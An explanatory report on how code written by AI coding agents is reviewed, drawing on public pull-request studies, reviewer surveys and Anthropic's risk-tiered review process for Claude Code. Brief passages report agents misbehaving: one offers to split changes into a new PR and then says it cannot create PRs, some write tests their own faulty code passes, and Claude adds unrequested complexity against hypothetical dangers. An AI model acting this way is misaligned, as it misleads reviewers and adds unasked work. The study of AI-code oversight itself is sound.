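The same article describes data from CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically builds and tests code. Across 28.7 million runs, average activity rose by 59% in a year. But for the median team, activity rose by only 15% on branches where engineers prepare changes and fell by 7% on the main version of the code. The average and the median differ because a minority of teams can produce most of the growth.

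O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* concludes from these figures that less of the additional code reaches production. That is plausible for the median team, but a 7% fall in runs could also mean that the team merged fewer, larger changes. Only 70.8% of runs on the main version succeeded, the lowest share in more than five years. This suggests more broken builds, which automated tests can catch before customers notice. It does not measure incidents or show how closely anyone had reviewed the code.

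## Agent-written pull requests in public repositories

Anyone can read a public PR on GitHub, along with its comments and outcome, so researchers have examined agents' work there in more detail than companies usually allow. Most agent-written PRs in these public projects get no review. This is the most quoted finding, but PRs written by people in the same projects go without review about as often.

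### How researchers identify agents' work

Most agents leave a trace that identifies their pull requests. Codex, Copilot and Cursor work on branches whose names begin with "codex/", "copilot/" and "cursor/". Cognition's Devin has its own GitHub account, and Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, searched for these traces to build AIDev, the dataset used in most research on agents' public pull requests.

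*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the larger version, which contains 932,791 PRs from 116,211 repositories, up to August 1, 2025. It includes comments, reviews and code changes for only 33,596 of them, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub users star projects they like or want to follow). Codex wrote 65% of this smaller set and Claude Code 1.4%, according to the counts in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). An average across "agents" in AIDev therefore mostly reflects Codex in its first few months.

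The traces also miss some agents' work. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that an agent may submit a PR under the account of the person who started it. If that person also renames the branch, the PR looks human. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) removed 1,044 of the 6,618 PRs in AIDev's human comparison sample, nearly one in six, because a bot or an agent had written them. Studies that kept these PRs probably understate the differences between agents and people.

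### Acceptance and speed

Li and colleagues compared 7,122 agent PRs with the human sample in repositories with more than 500 stars. In July 2026, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh published *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, a comparison that includes 9,428 agent PRs from 489 Python repositories, with data up to November 2025. They estimated each agent's chance of having a PR merged after allowing for differences between projects.

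| Author | Merged, 2025 study | Rejected, 2025 study | Median time to merge, 2025 study | Chance of a merge, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 3.9 hours | About 85% (unadjusted) |
| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 0.3 hours | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 6.9 hours | 84.3% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 2.4 hours | 63.9% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.2 hours | 43.0% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 17.2 hours | 59.6% |

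Part of the gap in the 2025 study comes from PRs that were still open, as about 30% of Copilot's were. Among PRs with a decision, maintainers merged 83% of those written by people, 75% of Codex's and 54% of Copilot's. The 2026 study avoids this problem by leaving out open PRs.

The choice of projects also affects merge rates. Maintainers in the 2026 study merged 90% of Codex's PRs, a higher share than for people. The adjustment lowered Codex's rate to 73.5%, which suggests that many of its PRs came from a few projects that merged nearly everything it wrote. Claude Code's high estimate is based on only 219 PRs and does not differ significantly from Codex's.

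A rejection is also weak evidence of bad code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent PRs by hand and concluded that outcomes reflect both the agent's ability and the project's way of working. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that a third of the rejections had no visible reason. A merge can likewise overstate the agent's ability. The same paper cites a finding that maintainers merged most of Claude Code's PRs, but nearly half only after a person had revised them.

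Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent PRs with the same number of merged human PRs. The agent PRs merged somewhat faster and had more comments, but the differences were small. In a random pair of one agent PR and one human PR, the agent PR has more comments about 14 percentage points more often than it has fewer. Both groups had a median of one comment, but a few long discussions raised the average for agent PRs to 2.24, compared with 1.54 for human PRs.

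Agents' and people's pull requests did not differ significantly in the number of changed lines overall, though Claude Code and Devin made larger changes than people did, and Copilot made smaller ones. Agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to be identified as the source of a bug that was later fixed. This is mildly reassuring, but the method misses bugs that no one has fixed yet.

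### The 11.8% figure

Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-written code than over human-written code. The study covered 278,790 conversations, but people opened only 6,519 of them (2.3%) about an agent's code and 116,874 about human-written code. AI reviewers started the rest. Other papers often quote the 11.8% figure next to the total number of conversations, which makes the evidence look broader than it is.

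Each conversation concerns one block of changed lines, and a round is a single comment. The average rose from 1.76 to about 1.97 comments per conversation, or roughly one more comment for every five conversations. Many of the additional comments came from the agents, which joined about two thirds of the conversations about their code. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to move some changes to a separate PR and then told the reviewer it could not create PRs. That exchange clearly gave the reviewer more work, but an agent's reply of "done" after a correct fix also counts as a round.

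Reviewers' comments on human-written and agent-written code differed more in content than in number. Questions and remarks aimed at understanding the code made up 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human-written code and 17% of those on agent-written code. Reviewers may expect poor answers from an agent, or they may care less about its reasons. Either way, they probably learn less about the code from the discussion.

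The study also classified code by the account that opened the PR, so an agent's PR counted as human-written if a person's account opened it. So the 6,519 conversations are probably mostly about PRs from agents with their own accounts, such as Devin and Copilot. Devin and Copilot are also two of the three agents whose merged PRs drew significantly more comments than people's in the July 2026 comparison, while Codex's drew fewer.

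### Faster merging, lower acceptance and more discussion

These findings are compatible because they describe different sets of PRs. Time to merge covers only merged PRs, the acceptance rate covers all PRs, and a few long discussions can raise the average number of comments.

Many of the fast merges probably involve only one person. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that the same account submitted and merged the PR in 77.5% of merged agent PRs, compared with 57.6% of merged human PRs. The share of merged agent PRs involving only one person may be higher, because when Devin submits a PR from its own account, the submitter and merger are recorded as different accounts even if the person who merged it also assigned the task.

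Suppose agents write 100 PRs. The people directing them merge 55 within 20 minutes, without comment. The other 45 go to maintainers who did not ask for them. These PRs get eight comments each, and the maintainers merge 15 of them after two days. Overall, 70% are merged, the median merge takes less than 20 minutes, and the average PR has 3.6 comments. Suppose people write another 100 PRs that get 1.5 comments each, and maintainers merge 85 of them after about four hours. The agents' PRs have a shorter median merge time than these, but a lower merge rate and more comments on average.

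Yoshioka and colleagues also found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of a merge for human PRs but 2.8% lower odds for agents' PRs. Reviewers may comment on a person's PR out of interest, but they more often comment on an agent's PR because something needs correcting.

### Where the "no review" figure comes from

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61.4% of the 33,596 agent PRs in AIDev's smaller set. They also compared agent and human PRs in repositories that had both.

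| Recorded review | All agent PRs | Agent PRs, shared repositories | Human PRs, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing agent PRs about as often as human PRs. In the other repositories, about 74% of agent PRs had no recorded review. AIDev's human sample came from the more popular projects, so these other repositories are probably smaller and have fewer people available to review PRs. Li and colleagues had found no explicit review for 58.2% of agent PRs and 75.3% of human PRs in popular projects.

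People's comments on agents' pull requests (PRs) were less often about the code. About 26% were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on human PRs. Excluding these instructions and similar commands to other automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent PR and 0.74 per human PR. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks".

The 61.4% is also probably too high as a measure of missing reviews. Duma and colleagues counted every PR without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had formally approved it. Their total of 39,122 comments matches the number in AIDev's table of general discussion comments. AIDev stores formal verdicts and comments on particular lines in two other tables, which the study appears to have left out.

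*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) used a stricter measure, formal review by a person other than the author, in better-staffed projects: public repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. About 80% of PRs with no sign of AI use had such a review. The rate for AI-written PRs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the analysis by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. Among "fleet operators", a term that suggests people running many agents, the rate was below 30%. The drop in review may therefore depend more on how many agents a person runs than on whether they use AI.

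### Changes that one person directs, reads and merges

Someone may have read a PR carefully even if GitHub records no review. A programmer with a personal project can give Codex a task, read the diff in Codex's interface, ask for a correction there, and only then open a PR and merge it. GitHub then records a PR that was open for a minute and had no reviewer, just as it would if she had never looked at the code.

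Codex's median time to merge, 18 minutes, is ambiguous for the same reason. Codex proposes a PR after finishing its work, so a person may have read the code before the measured time begins. Copilot opens its PR before writing the code, which usually takes about 13 minutes, so its time to merge includes the writing.

Even a careful review by the person who directed the agent differs from a second person's review, because a misunderstanding that shaped her instructions may also affect her review, and nobody else learns the code. But a project with one maintainer never had a second reviewer, so agents did not remove that protection.

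### Why public projects differ from companies

Public projects are a poor guide to review at companies, in part because many have no second person to review a change, whereas an employer can require a colleague's approval. Public projects also get changes they never requested, so a low acceptance rate may reflect unwanted changes as well as faulty ones. Unwanted changes are less likely at a company, where engineers mostly work on tasks the company wants done.

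*Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, notes that agents are often easier to identify in public repositories. The public record still omits conversations in person or in private chat, where much of a small team's review may happen.

Extra output also spreads differently in the two settings. Li and colleagues describe a developer who submitted 164 agent-written PRs in three days, after submitting 176 without agents in the previous three years. In a company, that developer's colleagues and manager would notice the extra reading and could ask for fewer PRs. An outside contributor to public repositories can spread the same number across dozens of projects whose maintainers don't talk to each other.

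### How volunteer maintainers have responded

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) is a study of more than two million PRs and issues in 294 widely used repositories. The researchers used earlier trends to predict what would have happened in 2025 without the spread of AI-written contributions. PR volume was higher than predicted and merge rates were lower. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18.18% below the prediction in relative terms; for example, a predicted rate of 50% would become about 41%. The method can't separate the effect of AI-written contributions from that of other changes in 2025, which may also have contributed.

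Many popular projects have responded with written rules. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found 281 AI policies across the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and 36 other well-known projects and organizations. Of these, 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use, 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, and 43.4% hold the human contributor accountable. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) examined an earlier set of 118 policies and found that 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22% discouraged them.

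Disclosing AI use helps maintainers decide what to review first, but it does not shorten the review. Requiring contributors to understand their code could shorten it, if they comply. The terminal program Ghostty has such a rule and penalizes low-effort AI submissions. The Linux kernel requires a person to sign off on AI-assisted work and marks it with an "Assisted-by" tag.

Other projects limit what reaches them. Besides closing strangers' PRs automatically, the open-source project Pi takes breaks from open-source contributions, which *The Final Bottleneck* calls "OSS vacations". In January 2026, the cURL project, which makes a data-transfer tool, ended its six-year program of paying for reports of security flaws, after the share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. On a mailing list for open-source mentors, one person wrote that several groups within the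 Python project were taking the year off because of burnout. According to *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub introduced settings for access to PRs in February 2026 and, in June, a limit on open PRs from people without write access.

### Who bears the cost of reading

Someone who directs an agent and merges its work chooses how much to read and usually has to deal with the consequences. In a public repository, the maintainer has to read agent-written pull requests from strangers, who may get the credit. In sources used by Afroz and colleagues, some maintainers said that people were collecting merged PRs for their résumés.

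Automatically closing agent-written PRs from strangers can be sensible even when some of them are good. Suppose five strangers each spend five minutes getting an agent to write a PR, and a maintainer spends 30 minutes reviewing each one and merges only one. She has spent two and a half hours to get one useful change. If she could have directed her own agent to make that change and checked its work in an hour, closing all five unread would have saved her an hour and a half.

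An employer pays for both the submitter's time and the reviewer's, so it has a reason to make engineers check their agents' work before submitting it. A volunteer project lacks an employer's authority over outside contributors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when generated code arrives without a clear reason, evidence that it works, or a person who will maintain it. Rules on human involvement are meant to return that work to the submitter, but maintainers often have to start the review to find out whether the submitter followed them.

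A project that refuses contributions from strangers loses little code at first. Rahman and colleagues cite an older finding that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.73% of the commits. The greater harm comes later, because some casual contributors become maintainers. Afroz and colleagues warn that a project that excludes them to protect its reviewers may eventually have too few people to review code.

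## What reviewers say in surveys and interviews

A company's records show when someone approved a change, but not whether they read it, so in 2026 several research groups asked reviewers about their work. Reviewers said that they often read less thoroughly than they want to, and that they hold AI-written code to a higher standard than human-written code. Activity records and experiments support the first claim better than the second.

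### Who took part

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, including 17 chosen for commenting on the most PRs in two large repositories. They then surveyed 2,590 developers at the same company, about 9% of those they emailed. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so many of the percentages come from about 250 to 900 people.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* and *Plausible Is Not Enough* appear to report the same survey, in which Rahman and colleagues questioned 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Nearly half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written PRs. Respondents answered matched questions about PRs written by people and PRs generated mainly by AI.

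For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads by practitioners and had a language model label passages in a sample of 3,100. From these labels, they built a diagram of 26 factors, such as review load and code quality, with 67 proposed links between them. The links reflect what practitioners argue, and the researchers have not tested them. Some of the posts may be advertising or written by AI.

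People who approve without commenting are probably underrepresented in both surveys. Newman and colleagues invited only developers who had posted a comment in the previous six weeks, and Rahman and colleagues found some of their respondents among people who had posted review comments.

### Choosing what to read closely

Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked about managing their attention, 57% were selective about what they examined within a PR. About 40% sorted their queue by importance or by where they could contribute the most, and 36% judged a PR's risk before deciding how much attention to give it.

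Reviewers used to base some of these decisions on who had written the code. One interviewee had reviewed less rigorously when the author usually wrote working code, but now felt that every PR needed scrutiny "as if an intern has written the code". Rahman and colleagues found a similar difference between human-written and AI-written PRs. For PRs written by people, 77.9% of respondents said the author's track record influenced their initial trust. For AI-written PRs, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and only 32.3% considered the AI tool's reputation.

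Reviewers' willingness to accept a change also depends on its type. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to accept, without requesting more explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Written by a person | Generated by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
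| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Additional tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganizing code without changing its behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is largest for reorganized code. Tests check only the cases someone thought of, so a reviewer who accepts such a change partly trusts the author that nothing else will behave differently. Few respondents would have accepted either version of security-sensitive code without an explanation.

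These gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI-written code always came second, and it mentioned additional human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper limits.

Respondents also put off reviewing some AI-written PRs. The most common reasons were a vague or generic description (64.9%), a very large change that the author had not divided into clear parts (51.0%), and missing tests for new behavior (51.0%). Only 8.4% said they tried to review every PR fairly regardless of such problems.

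Selective review works only if reviewers can tell which changes are risky. A survey by LeadDev, a publisher and events company for engineering leaders, casts doubt on Bartolucci and Vivo's assumption that they can. In the survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effect on the rest of the system. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that the respondents were 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and that the sponsor was CodeRabbit, which sells an automated reviewer.

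### What convinces a reviewer to approve

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked respondents what most often persuades them that they have checked a change enough. For human-written PRs, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behavior (41.0%), ahead of being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves (28.5%). For AI-written PRs, 55.2% chose their own reasoning and 23.8% chose tests.

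Respondents were nevertheless more likely to run or inspect tests when checking AI-written code (65.0% compared with 52.1%). These answers are compatible because an agent that misunderstood the task may have written tests that its incorrect code passes. Running those tests shows a reviewer what the code does, but not whether it does what the task required.

Respondents were also stricter with AI-written PRs when they had remaining doubts. If they could not verify one part of a change in the time available but thought it was probably fine, 19.4% would block a PR written by a person and 43.9% would block an AI-written one. The share who would approve the PR and note the doubt was 19.8% for PRs written by a person and 5.5% for AI-written ones.

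If reviewers applied these standards consistently, review would take much longer, because reasoning through every critical case is slow and extra tests from an agent would not shorten it much. Reviewers' behavior shows little sign of such a large difference. At the company with 28 months of records, AI-labeled PRs went through no more rounds of revision than others, and the two largest labeling experiments found no detectable effect on reviewers' judgments.

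The experiments do not prove that respondents misdescribed themselves. Reviewing a short piece of code with a label on it is different from reviewing a large PR whose author cannot answer questions. Respondents may also have described what they do when they have time, while the records include days when they were short of it.

AI-written code often looks clean and conventional, and in the posts that Agarwal and colleagues collected, some practitioners argue that this makes reviewers less careful. Others have become suspicious of all AI-written code and read it more slowly. If both reactions are common, they could partly cancel out in studies that average across reviewers, leaving little measured effect even though many individuals had changed how they read.

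### Approving without a full reading

Newman and colleagues asked how often reviewers met particular problems, and whether these had become more or less common since AI-assisted coding began.

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PR was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
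| I reviewed less thoroughly than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The author's changes did not address my comments | 14% | 24% | 31% |

More than a third of respondents therefore said that their reviews fell short of their own standards at least half the time. The true share may be higher, since people rarely overstate their own carelessness. But a review can be less thorough than the reviewer wanted and still catch a serious fault, so the figure doesn't measure rubber-stamping.

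Interviewees described several sources of pressure. One said PR authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned a need to merge three PRs a week, and others said managers expected more output without allowing for review time. One said of colleagues that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs".

Automated reviewers can also contribute to shallow reading. Among developers who answered questions about AI review, 46% said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI comments.

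LeadDev asked a broader question and got more reassuring answers. According to Kerner, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But this could be true even at a company where reviews have become cursory. At the company He and colleagues studied, people still reviewed most PRs at the end of the study period, but usually approved them without a comment.

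Only 26% of respondents to the LeadDev survey were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they were mostly checking that the code ran and passed its tests. Reviewers in the last group can honestly report having reviewed a change, but they add little to what the automated tests already show.

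Almost half of the respondents (47%) said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. These organizations may also have people review the code. 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, but this does not reveal the faults the tool missed.

Agarwal and colleagues' analysis of public repositories shows why researchers need to ask reviewers what they did. The share of merged agent-written PRs with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human-written rate of about 14% by early 2026. They contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both could be true if people review more of the agents' PRs but examine each one less closely.

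Their results also depended on whether they counted the person who started the agent as an independent reviewer or as the author. For 40.1% of agent-written PRs, that person was the only one who examined the PR, while 21.5% of human-written PRs had no independent reviewer. Agent-written PRs receive more independent review than human-written ones if that person counts as a reviewer, and less if that person counts as the author. Whether the person read the code matters more than the classification, and an interviewer could ask about that.

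### Who answers for the code

Reviewers also rely on authors to explain their code and repair it later. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% said authors were now unable to explain or justify a change more often than before, while 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee recalled asking an author about a choice and being told that the AI "just did this and I left it like that". Another had spent review time trying to coach an author's agent through its mistakes, and felt that authors now had no responsibility.

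Rahman and colleagues found that 29.3% of respondents would pause the review of an AI-written PR if its ownership were unclear, compared with 14.6% for a human-written PR. When asked which information would help most at the start of a review, about twice as many respondents chose the statement "I can explain and maintain this change" for AI-written PRs as for human-written ones, but about the same share chose a named maintenance owner for both. Respondents seem to want evidence that someone understands the code, which a name alone does not provide.

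Respondents agree less about who is at fault when something goes wrong. LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. The most common answer reported was the person who requested the change, at 48%, while 14% chose the person who approved it. If most of the blame falls on the requester, an approver has less reason to read closely, and a requester who assumes someone else will check the code may not read it either.

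A company can reduce that risk by making authors review their own changes first. Newman and colleagues listed 14 measures, and respondents most often chose self-review before submission as one of the two most helpful (27%). Giving reviewers more context on what the author intended came second (26%). These are opinions, but they fit the Cisco finding on authors who annotated their own changes.

Respondents to the larger survey were less critical of authors than the interviewees. They said authors ignored their comments less often than before and more often gave the context they needed in descriptions. Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees saw more careless submissions because they had heavier review loads and some worked on older code that AI handles poorly. The few people who do most of the reviewing may therefore have a much worse experience than the average reviewer.

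When authors show little effort, reviewers may stop teaching them. Rahman and colleagues asked an open question to which 73 of 128 respondents described matching their effort to the author's. At the company studied in *Level Up!*, 62% of respondents agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like opportunities for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Fewer (43%) agreed that review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase, and 38% disagreed.

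### Workload and fatigue

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% of respondents felt more mentally drained by code review than before AI-assisted coding, while 24% did not. 53% reported less patience and focus for it. One interviewee, who was asked to stay in full control of the code, "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

The amount of reading is one likely cause, because 77.8% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said more PRs have needed review since AI-written ones became common. Agarwal and colleagues' sources also blame the kind of work. Reviewers have to work out why code exists when nobody can explain it, and people who enjoy programming spend more of the day reading. If the kind of work is the main problem, reducing the number of PRs would help less than getting authors to explain them.

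Overseeing several agents may add to the strain, since most participants in the small Microsoft Research experiment found switching between sessions taxing. The larger survey did not compare fatigue among people who run different numbers of agents, so its results cannot show how much of the strain comes from supervising agents and how much from reviewing colleagues' PRs.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, cited by Scientific American, noted that engineers can end up helping coworkers finish incomplete software made by vibe coding, in which people rely on AI to write code without examining it closely. Some of this extra work doesn't appear in review records because it may not involve commenting on a PR.

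Surveys of engineering leaders mostly agree that review has become a bottleneck, but many of the organizations that publish them have something to sell. In the LeadDev survey, 45% named review capacity as the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. In *On to the Next Bottleneck*, by the venture capital firm Madrona, 57% named it, but respondents could name more than one bottleneck. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and described a "verification bottleneck". The agreement among these surveys is stronger evidence than any one of them, particularly because Chen and Stratton's records also show slower review.

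Undo, which sells debugging software, commissioned a survey on what happens after code is merged. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports the main conclusion that agents have moved the bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. This is plausible and fits the idea of understanding debt, but respondents' impressions cannot establish that failure rates rose or that AI caused any increase.

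The same caution applies to outages. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organizations have had outages because of AI code. An organization needs only one such outage to be counted, and most that write a lot of software have also had outages caused by people. The number of outages per thousand changes, given separately for AI-written and human-written code, would be more useful.

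### When people misjudge their own work

Self-reports are most useful for things only the reviewer knows, such as whether they felt hurried or skipped half the files. They are less reliable on speed and quality, where people can believe something that measurements contradict.

In a METR study published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterward believed it had reduced it by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%.

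AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. It is still a good reason to doubt developers' estimates of how much time a tool saves. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 68% thought AI had made their reviews faster and 78% thought it had made them better, but those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. They may have turned to AI because they already had too much to review, so their difficulty does not prove that AI failed to help.

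People can also misjudge the quality of their work. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 participants did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. A reviewer's confidence is similarly weak evidence that they understand the code. The 26% in LeadDev's survey who were very confident might do worse on a test of the code than some who admitted missing details.

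Managers' answers are also less reliable because many companies do not measure what the surveys cover. In Madrona's survey, 63% of respondents relied mainly on anecdotal feedback and team sentiment to judge the effects of AI. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organizations track defects that reach production. A manager who reports that quality has held steady may simply not have heard of any problems.

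A company could get better answers by asking a random sample of reviewers, on the day they approve a change, which files they read and what the change does, then comparing their answers with the code and with how long they had it open. An accurate description would suggest that a reviewer who left no comments had still read the change carefully. A vague or wrong one would be much better evidence of rubber-stamping than the lack of comments. The company would have to keep the answers out of performance reviews, or reviewers would have a reason to claim they had read everything.

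## How Anthropic reviews code that Claude writes

Most respondents to the LeadDev survey said that people still review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Anthropic has deliberately moved away from this practice. When it launched its automated reviewer in March 2026, Anthropic described approval as "still a human call". By October, the team that builds Claude Code was letting some low-risk changes merge without human approval, and in November Anthropic launched tools that let its customers do the same.

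### How fast the code grew

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's release in February 2025. Company leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90% or more, but those figures include scripts and experimental code.

The number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as many as in 2024. At the same reading pace, that much code takes eight times as long to read. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity and not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied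 their output by about four, and the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

Results are a better measure of value than the amount of code. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The work would have been just as valuable if Claude had achieved the same reduction with 80 fixes.

Anthropic (2026) gives another measure in a post about its source control, the system that stores and merges versions of its code. It averaged about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and reports merging over 30,000 a day as of September. The post includes a chart, which Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes in more detail:

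| Period in 2026 | Merged changes per day |
|---|---|
| January, weekdays | About 1,000 |
| Late May, weekdays | About 3,000 |
| Mid-July, weekdays | 6,000 to 8,000 |
| Mid-August | Over 10,000 |
| Early September | About 17,000 |
| September 9, the peak | 30,401 |

The company therefore seems to have compared an average for May with a single peak day in September. The rise from a late-May weekday to early September is nearly sixfold, which is still very fast but about half the increase between the two headline figures.

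The unit being counted changed over the same months. Between late May and mid-July, Anthropic replaced almost all of its pull requests with "change requests" in Antique, its in-house review tool. If people or agents submit work in smaller pieces in Antique, the count would rise even if the amount of code stayed the same. Merges, like lines of code, also vary greatly in value.

Merges per day can't be converted into review load without two more numbers:

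changes read per person = merged changes × share that people read / number of reviewers

Suppose 1,000 people read 80% of the 2,500 daily changes in May, with one reader per change. Each person would have read two a day. If 1,500 people read 80% of 17,000 daily changes in September, each would have read about nine. If they read only 10%, each would have read about one, so the load per person would have roughly halved while merges grew almost sevenfold.

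Refactoring's *Shipping like Claude Code* describes an earlier period when about 10 engineers on the Claude Code team each made about five releases a day. That headcount does not fill the gap, because Anthropic counted these merges in its monorepo, a large shared repository, and Claude Code has a separate one.

*Anthropic's Scion* (Steve Newman, 2026) quotes the company's account of replacing git, which its monorepo had outgrown. Seven people built a new system called Scion and several related tools, and moved the monorepo to it in five months. Tests and research jobs now fetch their code in seconds instead of minutes. Anthropic adds that removing each bottleneck immediately leads to more code. If that is also true of review, faster review will bring engineers more changes and may not reduce their load.

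### Removing people one area at a time

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview published in July (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar described how the team reduced human review. When Claude Code was new, Wu read every permission request "extremely carefully" and often refused. At first, people also reviewed every change to the product. The team then looked for groups of files where the automated reviewer was catching all the issues, and stopped requiring human review for those files. This took more than six months.

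As of July, code owners (the engineers responsible for particular areas) still reviewed by hand every change to the most critical parts of the product, including the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. Claude increasingly did the whole review for changes to the "outer layers". Wu said the team was trying to reach a point where people don't need to be in the loop.

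Dropping human review one area at a time is more careful than dropping it everywhere at once. But a team can check that its automated reviewer catches everything people catch only while people are still reviewing. After they stop, the team will notice a missed fault only if it causes trouble. The team could keep comparing the two by still sending a random tenth of the changes in those areas to a person.

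People are also less involved at the start of the process. By July, Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in a team's Slack channels, was landing 65% of the product engineering team's PRs. A team can tell it to watch a channel for bug reports, open a PR to fix each one, and tag the engineer who last worked on that code. Then no engineer has thought through the task before the code is written, so a person who approves the change may be the first to consider whether it should be made.

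### One change through seven layers

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Lunt and Osmani, 2026) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's review process. It treats whether a person has read the code as an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. The team therefore uses several checks, each meant to stop some of the faults that the others miss.

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to add a setting that hides finished tasks. Before a PR exists, Claude runs the tests and the build, and it may compare a screenshot with the design. A second agent then reviews the diff in a fresh context. Song found no significant benefit from a fresh context alone, so running the code is probably more valuable than the second agent's review.

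Once the PR is open, automatic checks test the change on several operating systems and confirm that the product still builds. A failure blocks the merge. Several Claude agents look for bugs at the same time, and other agents vote on each finding before it reaches the PR. A separate security review follows, and unresolved findings from either review also block the merge.

Agents can keep a review going for many rounds. One PR went through more than fifty overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. For the engineers who built Scion, reviews in which Claude attacked its own work were very effective, but people had to stop Claude from adding complexity to guard against hypothetical dangers.

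Next, a model called a classifier sorts the PR by risk, which determines whether it needs approval from zero, one or two people. This is called risk-tiered approval. Some files always need a person's approval regardless of the classifier's result, including billing code, the program that updates Claude Code on users' computers, and the settings for the automatic checks. An agent's approval never counts toward the number of people required.

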